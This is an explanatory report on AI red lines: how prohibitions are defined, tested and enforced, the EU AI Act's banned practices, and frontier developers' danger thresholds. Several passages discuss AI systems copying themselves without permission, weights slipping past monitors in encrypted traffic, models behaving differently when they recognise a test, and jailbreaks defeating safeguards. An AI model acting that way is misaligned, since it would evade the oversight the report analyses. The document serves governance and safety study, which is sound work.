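# Red Lines in AI Governance: How They Are Set, Enforced and Made Public

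## What a red line is and what it takes to apply one

A red line in AI governance is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with one, that is meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Examples include a ban on mass surveillance with AI and a refusal to release any model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists seven domains in which participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a policy meeting, judged red lines necessary: manipulation and children's safety; loss of control over AI systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; AI in sole charge of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice. Someone must still turn each domain into a limit that can be applied to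 a particular system at a particular time, and many disputes about red lines arise at this step. It is also unclear whether a red line holds when one company or government states it alone, in its own terms or in secret, especially where officials invoke national security.

The phrase "red line" comes from diplomacy, where it took on its present meaning in the 1970s. In *Thin Red Lines*, Guzansky (2013) describes a red line between states as a tripwire, with a government naming a prohibited act and letting the other side know, openly or by hint, what retaliation to expect. Writers on AI also use the term for a prohibition, but they are often vaguer about what happens if it is broken. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, OECD.AI, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours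 that are too dangerous or unethical to permit. It acknowledges that existing red lines are often voluntary and sometimes lack clear definitions or robust enforcement.

### Red lines, ordinary rules and thresholds

A red line prohibits something regardless of its benefits. Ordinary rules leave room to weigh costs against benefits, so a factory may emit some smoke, and a hospital may share a patient's records if the reason is good enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) defines a red line as a prohibition that ranks above the model's performance or utility. There are many precedents outside AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, cite the regimes against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as things to prohibit rather than carefully manage. Randolph and Rotenberg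 (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, give the more everyday example of lawn darts, which the US consumer safety regulator banned in 1988 after only a few deaths. They also argue that an AI impact assessment has no real consequence unless "no go" is a possible result.

The related terms "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" cause confusion. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, that triggers set precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. It advises companies to decide how much risk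 is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly on capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as the usual practice, with capability used as a proxy for risk.

A model's capabilities are only a rough proxy for the harm it could cause. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and how good the target's defences are. A capability threshold works as a red line only where the response set in advance is to stop. At other thresholds, a developer may tighten its security and carry on.

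### Uses and behaviours

A use red line limits what people do with AI, while a behaviour red line limits what the system itself does, even when a user asks for it. Surveillance and impersonation, both examples in the OECD.AI explainer, can fall under either. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces is a use red line. The software may be capable of such surveillance, but whoever deploys it for that purpose breaks the rule. The matching behaviour red line would stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) from tracking the neighbours' movements, even if its owner wants it to for security. Similarly, a ban on directing an AI to mimic a real person limits users, while a rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human limits the chatbot.

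The difference affects when a red line can be enforced. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, expects forbidden uses to be penalised after the fact, as with most limits on human conduct. For forbidden behaviours, it expects some mix of design requirements beforehand and penalties afterwards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the international debate has leaned towards red lines on capabilities, which would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability. This is stricter than a red line on behaviour. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen but reliably refuses to do so has the capability without crossing the behaviour red line. If a user then gets the explanation through a jailbreak, a way around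 the model's safeguards, the model crosses that line even though its capability hasn't changed.

### Six things a line needs

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes a rule that ranks above all others: AI shall not, on its own and outside its authority, do gross harm to human life, dignity or fundamental rights, or evade legitimate human control. The paper acknowledges that nobody can mechanically determine what counts as "harm" or "human control", and that someone has to break the rule down into verifiable sub-rules.

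Enforcing a red line requires six things: a stated prohibition, definitions of its terms, an observable indicator, a cut-off on that indicator, a person or body that decides, and a consequence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives an overlapping list for deterrence between states: the red line must be monitorable, clearly communicated and related to an unwanted action, and whoever drew it must be able and willing to carry out the threat.

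The rule that an AI may not copy itself without permission is one of the plainest red lines. The OECD.AI explainer describes it as easier to define than a ban on "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Applying the rule still requires someone to make choices at every step.

The wording of a red line determines whether it prohibits an act or an ability. A model that can copy itself but never does complies with the rule "may not copy itself" but breaches the rule "must be unable to copy itself."

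Then "copy", "itself" and "permission" need definitions. Sending a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, to another computer is copying on any reading. Starting a second session of the same model through the developer's ordinary interface is less clearly copying, though it might work just as well for an agent trying to replicate. The World Economic Forum version of the rule covers only autonomous copying, while the much broader OECD.AI version also covers an AI that improves itself without human approval. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that the term "self-improvement" is a problem because it could cover even a compiler optimisation, a routine automatic speed-up of program code.

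The OECD.AI explainer suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. An agent clearly has permission to copy itself when an engineer tells it to start ten copies, and clearly lacks it when it sends its weights to a server its operator doesn't know about. But an agent told to keep a website running might start a second instance of itself when traffic rises, and someone would have to rule on whether its instructions allowed that.

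The indicator is whatever the people applying the rule will look at. Testers might put the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, leave open a route for copying and see whether the model uses it. They might score it on the separate skills that copying takes, such as obtaining server space. Or the operator might log outgoing traffic from the live system. A sandbox run gives evidence of what the model is inclined to do, a skills test of what it can do and a traffic log of what it has done, and a model can look safe on one and alarming on another. People tend to favour whatever is easiest to count. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argued that Cold War debates focused on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and neglected Soviet goals, and that a similar preference for tangible indicators later confounded the United States and its allies over Iran.

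A cut-off of zero copies is incomplete without a number of trials. If a model copies itself in one run out of a thousand, a hundred test runs will produce no copies about 90% of the time, but a million runs in ordinary use will produce about a thousand. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about three thousand runs without a copy. This assumes that ordinary use resembles the test. Jailbreaks come from directed search, as the OECD.AI explainer points out, so statistical error bounds are not enough. For red lines about help with weapons, the cut-off also needs a baseline against which to measure the help, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different ones.

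Someone must then decide whether the evidence meets the cut-off. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to lose from a negative finding. Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than who judges. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the developer has to prove compliance, but allows its release if a regulator has to prove a breach. The OECD.AI explainer proposes that policymakers, regulators and experts set the boundaries and that developers prove compliance, as operators of nuclear plants must. It adds that developers of many current language models probably could not do so, because the models' inner workings are too opaque and because a model that learns by imitating people can pick up unsafe conduct. Such proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. Jackson and colleagues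 caution that safety cases neither cover the whole range of risks nor produce numerical estimates.

The final element of a red line is the consequence for crossing it. The World Economic Forum explainer mentions fines, liability and automatic shutdown. But if an AI system has already copied itself elsewhere, shutting down the original does not stop the copy, and a fine cannot bring it back. Enforcing a red line against self-copying therefore depends mostly on tests before release. If the only consequence is a fine that a company can easily afford, it may also treat the fine as the price of crossing the line.

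### Stated and operational thresholds

A red line has two thresholds. The stated threshold is the limit as announced, for example that a model must not copy itself without permission. The operational threshold is the test, score, evidence or judgement that decides in practice whether a system has reached that limit. In this example, it might be no transfer of weights in three thousand sandbox runs, as judged by the developer's own safety team. The public usually hears the stated threshold, but the operational threshold determines what happens to the model.

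Sometimes a test is easier to pass than the wording of the red line suggests. The sandbox runs above would clear a model that leaves its weights alone but starts new sessions of itself through a rented server. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that the problem is structural, because testers define danger by particular prompts and outputs. The possible formulations are unlimited, and testers add new cases only after something has gone wrong. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues were also concerned about evaluation awareness, where a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Vague wording makes it hard to tell when a test falls short of the red line. Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon names a real concern but lacks the numbers that consistent enforcement needs. Almost any test can therefore pass for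 a fair reading of the phrase.

A test can also make the opposite error and catch harmless systems. A monitor that flags every unapproved second instance would stop the website agent, which harmed nobody. Capability tests are prone to this error because they measure what a model could do, so they stop a defender's security tool along with an attacker's. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* feared that premature red lines could handicap beneficial development. A single test can also make both errors. The monitor that stops the website agent would miss weights sent out in encrypted traffic.

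Outsiders can spot either error only if they can see how the test works. A red line is publicly legible when outsiders can tell what the limit is, who judges it and whether anyone has crossed it. Publishing the threshold tells them, at most, what the limit is.

### What makes a line good or weak

The World Economic Forum explainer lists three criteria for a red line: the prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable and cause severe harm if it occurs, and the rule should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times. Its own examples do not easily meet all three. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable, but what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and knowledge of the person asking. Defamation and discrimination mean different things in different jurisdictions. The proposed ban on physical attacks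 on humans might exempt authorised military use, in which case it would not apply in the same way across contexts. Self-copying is more clearly defined but, judging by the website agent, less obviously unacceptable.

Some gap between a red line and the danger behind it may be unavoidable. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking about runaway AI self-improvement, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. Participants disagreed about whether red lines are effective at all. A former researcher at a leading AI company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair summary of the case for a crude test that nobody can argue with.

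Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that red lines can work without being precise. They defend a scheme in which states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and they are replying to critics who find its red lines too vague. They point out that US generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Laws, too, often use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But they accept that a threat based on a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations. The argument is sound for the cases they pick, but many AI red lines lack the conditions that make vagueness workable there. Courts have defined "reasonable" over many rulings, and a nuclear power that leaves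 its threshold vague decides for itself when someone has crossed it. When a developer interprets its own vague limit, the vagueness favours the developer.

Disputes between states provide evidence of how vague red lines fail. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) used declassified documents on the Berlin Blockade and the Cuban Missile Crisis, together with data on land grabs since 1918. He found that states in a crisis look for grey areas in the other side's red line and take as much as they can without crossing it. They often do this by fait accompli, a unilateral gain that the other side must either accept or reverse by force. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a geographical grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman identifies four weaknesses that a red line can have, which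 are being arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

| Weakness | What is wrong | In a ban on self-copying |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing marks the chosen point as special, so a small step past it looks trivial | A limit of five unapproved copies, when six would be hardly any worse |
| Imprecise | The parties cannot tell where the line runs | "Permission", with no word on whether a general instruction counts |
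| Unverifiable | Whoever drew the line cannot tell whether someone has crossed it | Copies on servers that no inspector can see |
| Incomplete | Another route to the same harm stays open | A ban on moving weights that leaves a model free to start new sessions |

Iran's nuclear programme shows that a less arbitrary red line can be harder to monitor. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, reported that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usual in weapons. Inspectors could measure enrichment, but a line at 65 percent would have been hard to defend if Iran had gone to 66. Building a deliverable weapon is a much more natural place to draw a line, but Brewer and Miller warned that this work would be far harder to detect because inspectors did not track it.

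The four weaknesses can also be used to assess AI red lines, though the states Altman describes were rivals looking for loopholes, whereas an AI developer may drift over a line by accident or under commercial pressure. A gap in a red line makes room for both the deliberate and the unplanned crossing.

### Who draws the lines

Who sets a red line largely determines who judges breaches and what follows them. Legislatures ban practices by statute and give regulators or courts the power to punish. AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they set their own danger thresholds and state what they will do when a model reaches one. Customers and suppliers write limits into contracts, which bind only the parties that sign. Security agencies restrict systems on national-security grounds, sometimes under secret criteria. Groups of states put limits into treaties, or into declarations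 with no legal force. Campaigns, such as the one for an international agreement on red lines, cannot bind anyone, but they press governments and companies to act.

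## Practices the EU AI Act bans outright

The European Union wrote its red lines into a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems carry few duties or none, high-risk systems must meet many requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices whose risks the legislators judged unacceptable. Most of the bans cover selling or supplying a system as well as using it, so a regulator can act against the maker before anyone uses the system.

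Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law added two more, which cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material and apply from 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the full text of the original eight. The table summarizes all ten.

| Banned practice | What must also be true | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | None listed |
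| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship | Same as above | None listed |
| Social scoring | The score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None listed |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts |
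| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV | The scraping is untargeted and builds or expands a face recognition database | None listed |
| Inferring emotions | The person is at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data | The aim is to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police work |
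| Live face recognition and similar identification by police | It happens in a publicly accessible space | Three purposes, with safeguards |
| Sexual deepfakes | The material is realistic, the person is identifiable and has not explicitly consented | Edits that expose no more of the body and leave the sexual activity unchanged |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | The material meets the definition in existing EU law | Lawful purposes such as criminal investigation or safety testing |

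Nearly all of these bans are use red lines. The manipulation ban comes closest to a behaviour red line, because it also applies to a general-purpose chatbot that manipulates its users without being asked to. For the related ban on exploiting vulnerable people, *Boundaries Of AI* (Carette, 2026) gives the example of a game that monitors children's behaviour and gives them personalised rewards to keep them hooked.

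*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 academic commentary, divides the bans into absolute and relative ones. Only an absolute ban is a red line in the strict sense, because it applies whatever the benefits. The ban on face scraping, for example, has no exception for useful databases. The ban on social scoring is relative, because a regulator may have to weigh the treatment that follows from a score against what the person did to decide whether it is "disproportionate".

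### From the wording to a test: emotion recognition at work

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the first bans took effect. The guidelines split each ban into elements and give examples of what it does and does not cover. A full set of translations was not available until 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

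According to the Commission, the ban on emotion recognition applies only when four conditions are all met: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system identifies or infers emotions; this happens in a workplace or an educational institution; and the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

Suppose a call centre runs software that listens to its staff and flags the ones who sound angry. This meets all four elements, and the Commission gives almost the same case as an example of a banned practice. Small changes to the product or its purpose would take it out of the ban:

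- If the software listens to customers instead, the ban does not apply, even if the aim is to help staff cope with angry callers.
- If it reads written text and ignores voices, the ban does not apply, because text is not biometric data (data drawn from a person's body or movements). Typing rhythm does count as biometric.
- If it detects tiredness in a driver, it is measuring a physical state and not an emotion.
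- If it counts smiles, it is only observing an expression. If it concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy, it is inferring an emotion.
- If staff use it only for their own training, and the results never reach the human resources department or affect their work relationship, the Commission allows it.

The text of the ban refers simply to AI systems that infer emotions. The Commission took the limit to biometric data from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a phrase the ban does not use, and explained that it wanted the Act's rules on emotions to have a similar scope. An employer that runs its staff's chat messages through a sentiment tool therefore does not breach the ban, even though it may learn much the same thing as the call centre does. The Commission read other parts of the ban broadly. It counts job applicants as being in the workplace, and it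 says that a company cannot avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an "attitude".

Under the resulting test, an inspector would look at what data goes into the system, what comes out, whom it watches and why. There is no score or numerical threshold. Accuracy is irrelevant, since software that infers emotions badly is still inferring them, and doubts about the science were one of the legislators' reasons for the ban. Such a test is much easier to apply than one that depends on how dangerous a model is. The difficulty is finding out that a system is being used this way. The Commission accepts that the supplier of a general-purpose system may not know that a customer is using it to infer employees' emotions. It expects the supplier to forbid this in its terms of use and to act when it learns of a breach. The employer remains liable whatever the contract says.

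### The bans added in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the two newest bans. It is better known for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators explained in the preamble that the spread of "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, had created an urgent need for an explicit ban.

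Many ordinary image generators could produce such pictures if they had no safeguards, so banning the capability would have covered a large part of the industry. The legislators avoided this by writing separate tests for suppliers and users. A supplier breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce the material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A business that uses the system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material.

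*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, concludes that a supplier who relies on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. It is less clear how effective safeguards must be. The article itself requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, whereas the preamble requires only that they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither gives an acceptable failure rate. If a generator produces a banned image once in ten thousand determined attempts, a regulator could argue that its safeguards are adequate or that they are not, and the Commission's guidelines are too old to settle the question.

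The ban's reach over private individuals is also uncertain. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and William Fry interprets this as leaving them largely to national criminal law. But the European Commission wrote in its guidelines that criminal acts are never purely personal. On that reading, the Act might cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake at home, if doing so is a crime in the country concerned.

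### Investigators, fines and cases

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also polices unsafe products, to enforce the bans. Ireland has 15. These authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the bans for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions such as law enforcement. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties until a company complies. It must also publish its decisions, including the company's name and any fine.

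The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion, which is hard to treat as a routine business expense. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

These powers took effect in stages. The Act's penalty provisions began to apply on 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act more generally a year later, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the legislators acknowledged delays in setting up governance at national level.

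By early December 2026 the original bans had been law for 22 months, and no fine for breaking one had become widely known. The most relevant case fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In January 2026 the Commission used that law to open a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images, some possibly of children, appeared there in connection with its AI tool Grok. Article 5 of the AI Act did not mention such images then. It now does, but for AI built into a very large platform, the regulator still starts by looking at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires.

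Some campaigners worried that the AI Office would be too timid. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The campaigners were mainly concerned about general-purpose models, which have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice, but the Act's bans would also lose credibility if nobody enforced them.

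### Police use of live face recognition

The longest and most detailed part of Article 5 concerns police who identify people at a distance, in real time, in publicly accessible spaces. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
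- to find a suspect in one of a listed set of crimes that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, national law must allow it, and member states may set stricter rules. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. They may search only for the person they are targeting. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. The Commission publishes yearly figures without operational details.

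The ban leaves a good deal uncovered. It applies only to "real-time" identification, not to police who run recorded footage through the same software later. It also applies only to law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject to data protection law instead. And because it covers only use, companies can still sell these systems. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine public bodies, so a police force that breaks the ban may face no fine.

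### Military, defence and national-security uses

None of the ten bans applies to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because Article 2(3) excludes such systems from the whole Act. *Recital 24* of the preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, gives two reasons for excluding military and defence uses: the EU's treaties limit its role there, and international law is the more suitable framework.

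The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who is acting. The Act does not cover a private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency, but it does cover a police force that runs it to catch a robber. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, so a company that sells one system for both police work and national security must comply with the Act, as must anyone who moves a military system to civilian use. But the Commission adds that security agencies may still use such a dual-purpose system for their own ends.

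An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice and that the Act does too little to address this. For example, the Court of Justice treats preventing terrorism as part of national security, but Article 5 also lists a terrorist threat among the reasons police may use live face recognition. The same camera search for the same suspect could therefore need a court's approval or fall outside the Act, depending on how officials describe the operation. The Court has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and other laws may still apply. But someone would first have to learn of the operation and bring a case, and the Act's registration and reporting duties do not cover excluded uses.

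### Are the bans too narrow?

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* describes Article 5 as limited in scope. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, but a shop may do so with its customers. The ban on scraping covers faces but not voices. Police may not predict crime from someone's personality alone, but software that predicts where crimes will happen is generally outside the ban. Most systems that fall just outside a ban are legal but count as high-risk, so they will face requirements from December 2027 or later.

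The Commission argues in the guidelines that regulators should read the bans narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. The legislators defended the 2026 bans in similar terms, as "closely tailored" limits on free expression and business. When the guidelines came out, a Commission official told reporters that the aim was legal certainty for companies and regulators, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. Companies need to know what is banned in order to comply, and a regulator that fines a company billions of euros will have to defend its reading of the ban in court.

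This reply is persuasive where the narrow wording is also precise, as with the four-year sentence, but narrow wording can also be vague. To enforce the manipulation ban, a regulator has to show that a system "appreciably" impaired someone's ability to decide, that the person then chose differently, and that "significant" harm followed or was likely. Each condition narrows the ban and gives the regulator something more to prove. The scraping ban requires much less proof, and the Commission has closed a loophole by treating a database built group by group as untargeted if the end result is the same.

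The argument from enforceability is weakest for the police exceptions. A complete ban on live face recognition would be simpler to enforce, because any working system would be a breach. The better argument for the exceptions is that finding an abducted child can be worth the intrusion. Many people would agree, but this argument means that the legislators weighed the benefits of crossing the line and decided that some were large enough to justify it.

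## Danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Limits on AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon come mainly from the companies that build the models. None of the EU's ten bans covers them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

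Governments had already given similar advice. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* told developers to specify risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause. The US standards body NIST recommended in 2023 that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where catastrophic risks are present (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*).

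The Seoul promise was a red line in the strict sense because companies agreed to stop if risks passed a threshold, but each company could choose its own thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has since published a single authoritative set.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, also has two, High and Critical. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it still applied both levels to the models it released that November. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for these weapons,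 which the table gives in its 2025 wording.

| Threshold | The model can | The company must |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain a set of protections called ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon | Extend those protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
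| OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a human | Have sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Approve a safety case before general release |

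ASL-3 includes classifiers (filters that block dangerous conversations), checks on users who are exempt from them, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Each of the five thresholds allows a company to continue once it has suitable protections, so none is a red line in itself.

Each company judges its own protections. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. Google DeepMind also leaves approval to internal bodies.

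The evaluations are harder to define. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, has one set of biology tests for the High threshold and another for Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can do alone, including altering the DNA of three harmless organisms.

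These tests are informative, but they fall well short of showing whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If Bio-Probe's 21 results were yes-or-no questions, random guessing would get at least two-thirds of them right about 9% of the time. A weapon-maker also needs many things besides skill at predicting experiments.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, the company has to make a strong argument from whatever evidence it has. In practice, a few executives therefore judge whether a model has passed the threshold, informed by tests that change from model to model.

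### How the promise to stop weakened

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching it automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because the company no longer thought that level of ability justified the stricter safeguards. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with an overall argument that the model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

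That year, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Outsiders learned of them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 protections and had to meet that standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a jailbreak that works for thousands of users is a more likely route to a biological attack than theft by one of the few employees able to steal a model.

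The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model that had passed the relevant threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

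Two promises to delay remain, both conditional:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches them.

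Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. "Highly capable" refers to models that can automate AI research, so a model could pass both biology thresholds without triggering either promise. Anthropic adds that it may pause whenever it sees fit and would strongly consider doing so, but this does not oblige it to pause.

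In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI considered the rewrite honest about the company's constraints but warned that others might use it as a reason to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure offers little assurance, and it is better to drop such a promise openly than to break it without saying so. But an unconditional promise would have given competitors and regulators a commitment to hold Anthropic to.

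OpenAI's revisions are less drastic. Its 2025 framework replaced four risk levels with two and called for OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and it released Astra with stronger safeguards.

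OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was certain. It treated "cannot rule out" as enough, which put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. But it still released the model to the public within weeks of placing it at the highest level in its framework.

### Turning a limit into a number

British nuclear regulators use two risk thresholds for the most serious accidents. They treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. If ten plants ran for 40 years (400 plant-years), the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4% at the upper threshold and 0.04% at the lower one.

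The biology thresholds in the table contain no such number. To derive one from a nuclear-style limit, a company would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often they will get past its safeguards, and how much the model will then improve their chances. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use a model for a biological attack, that 1 in 100 gets past the safeguards, and that the company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an attack. On average, one person a year gets the model's full help, so the model may raise that person's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 10 gets past the safeguards, ten people a year get full help, and the model may raise each person's chance by at most 1 in 100,000.

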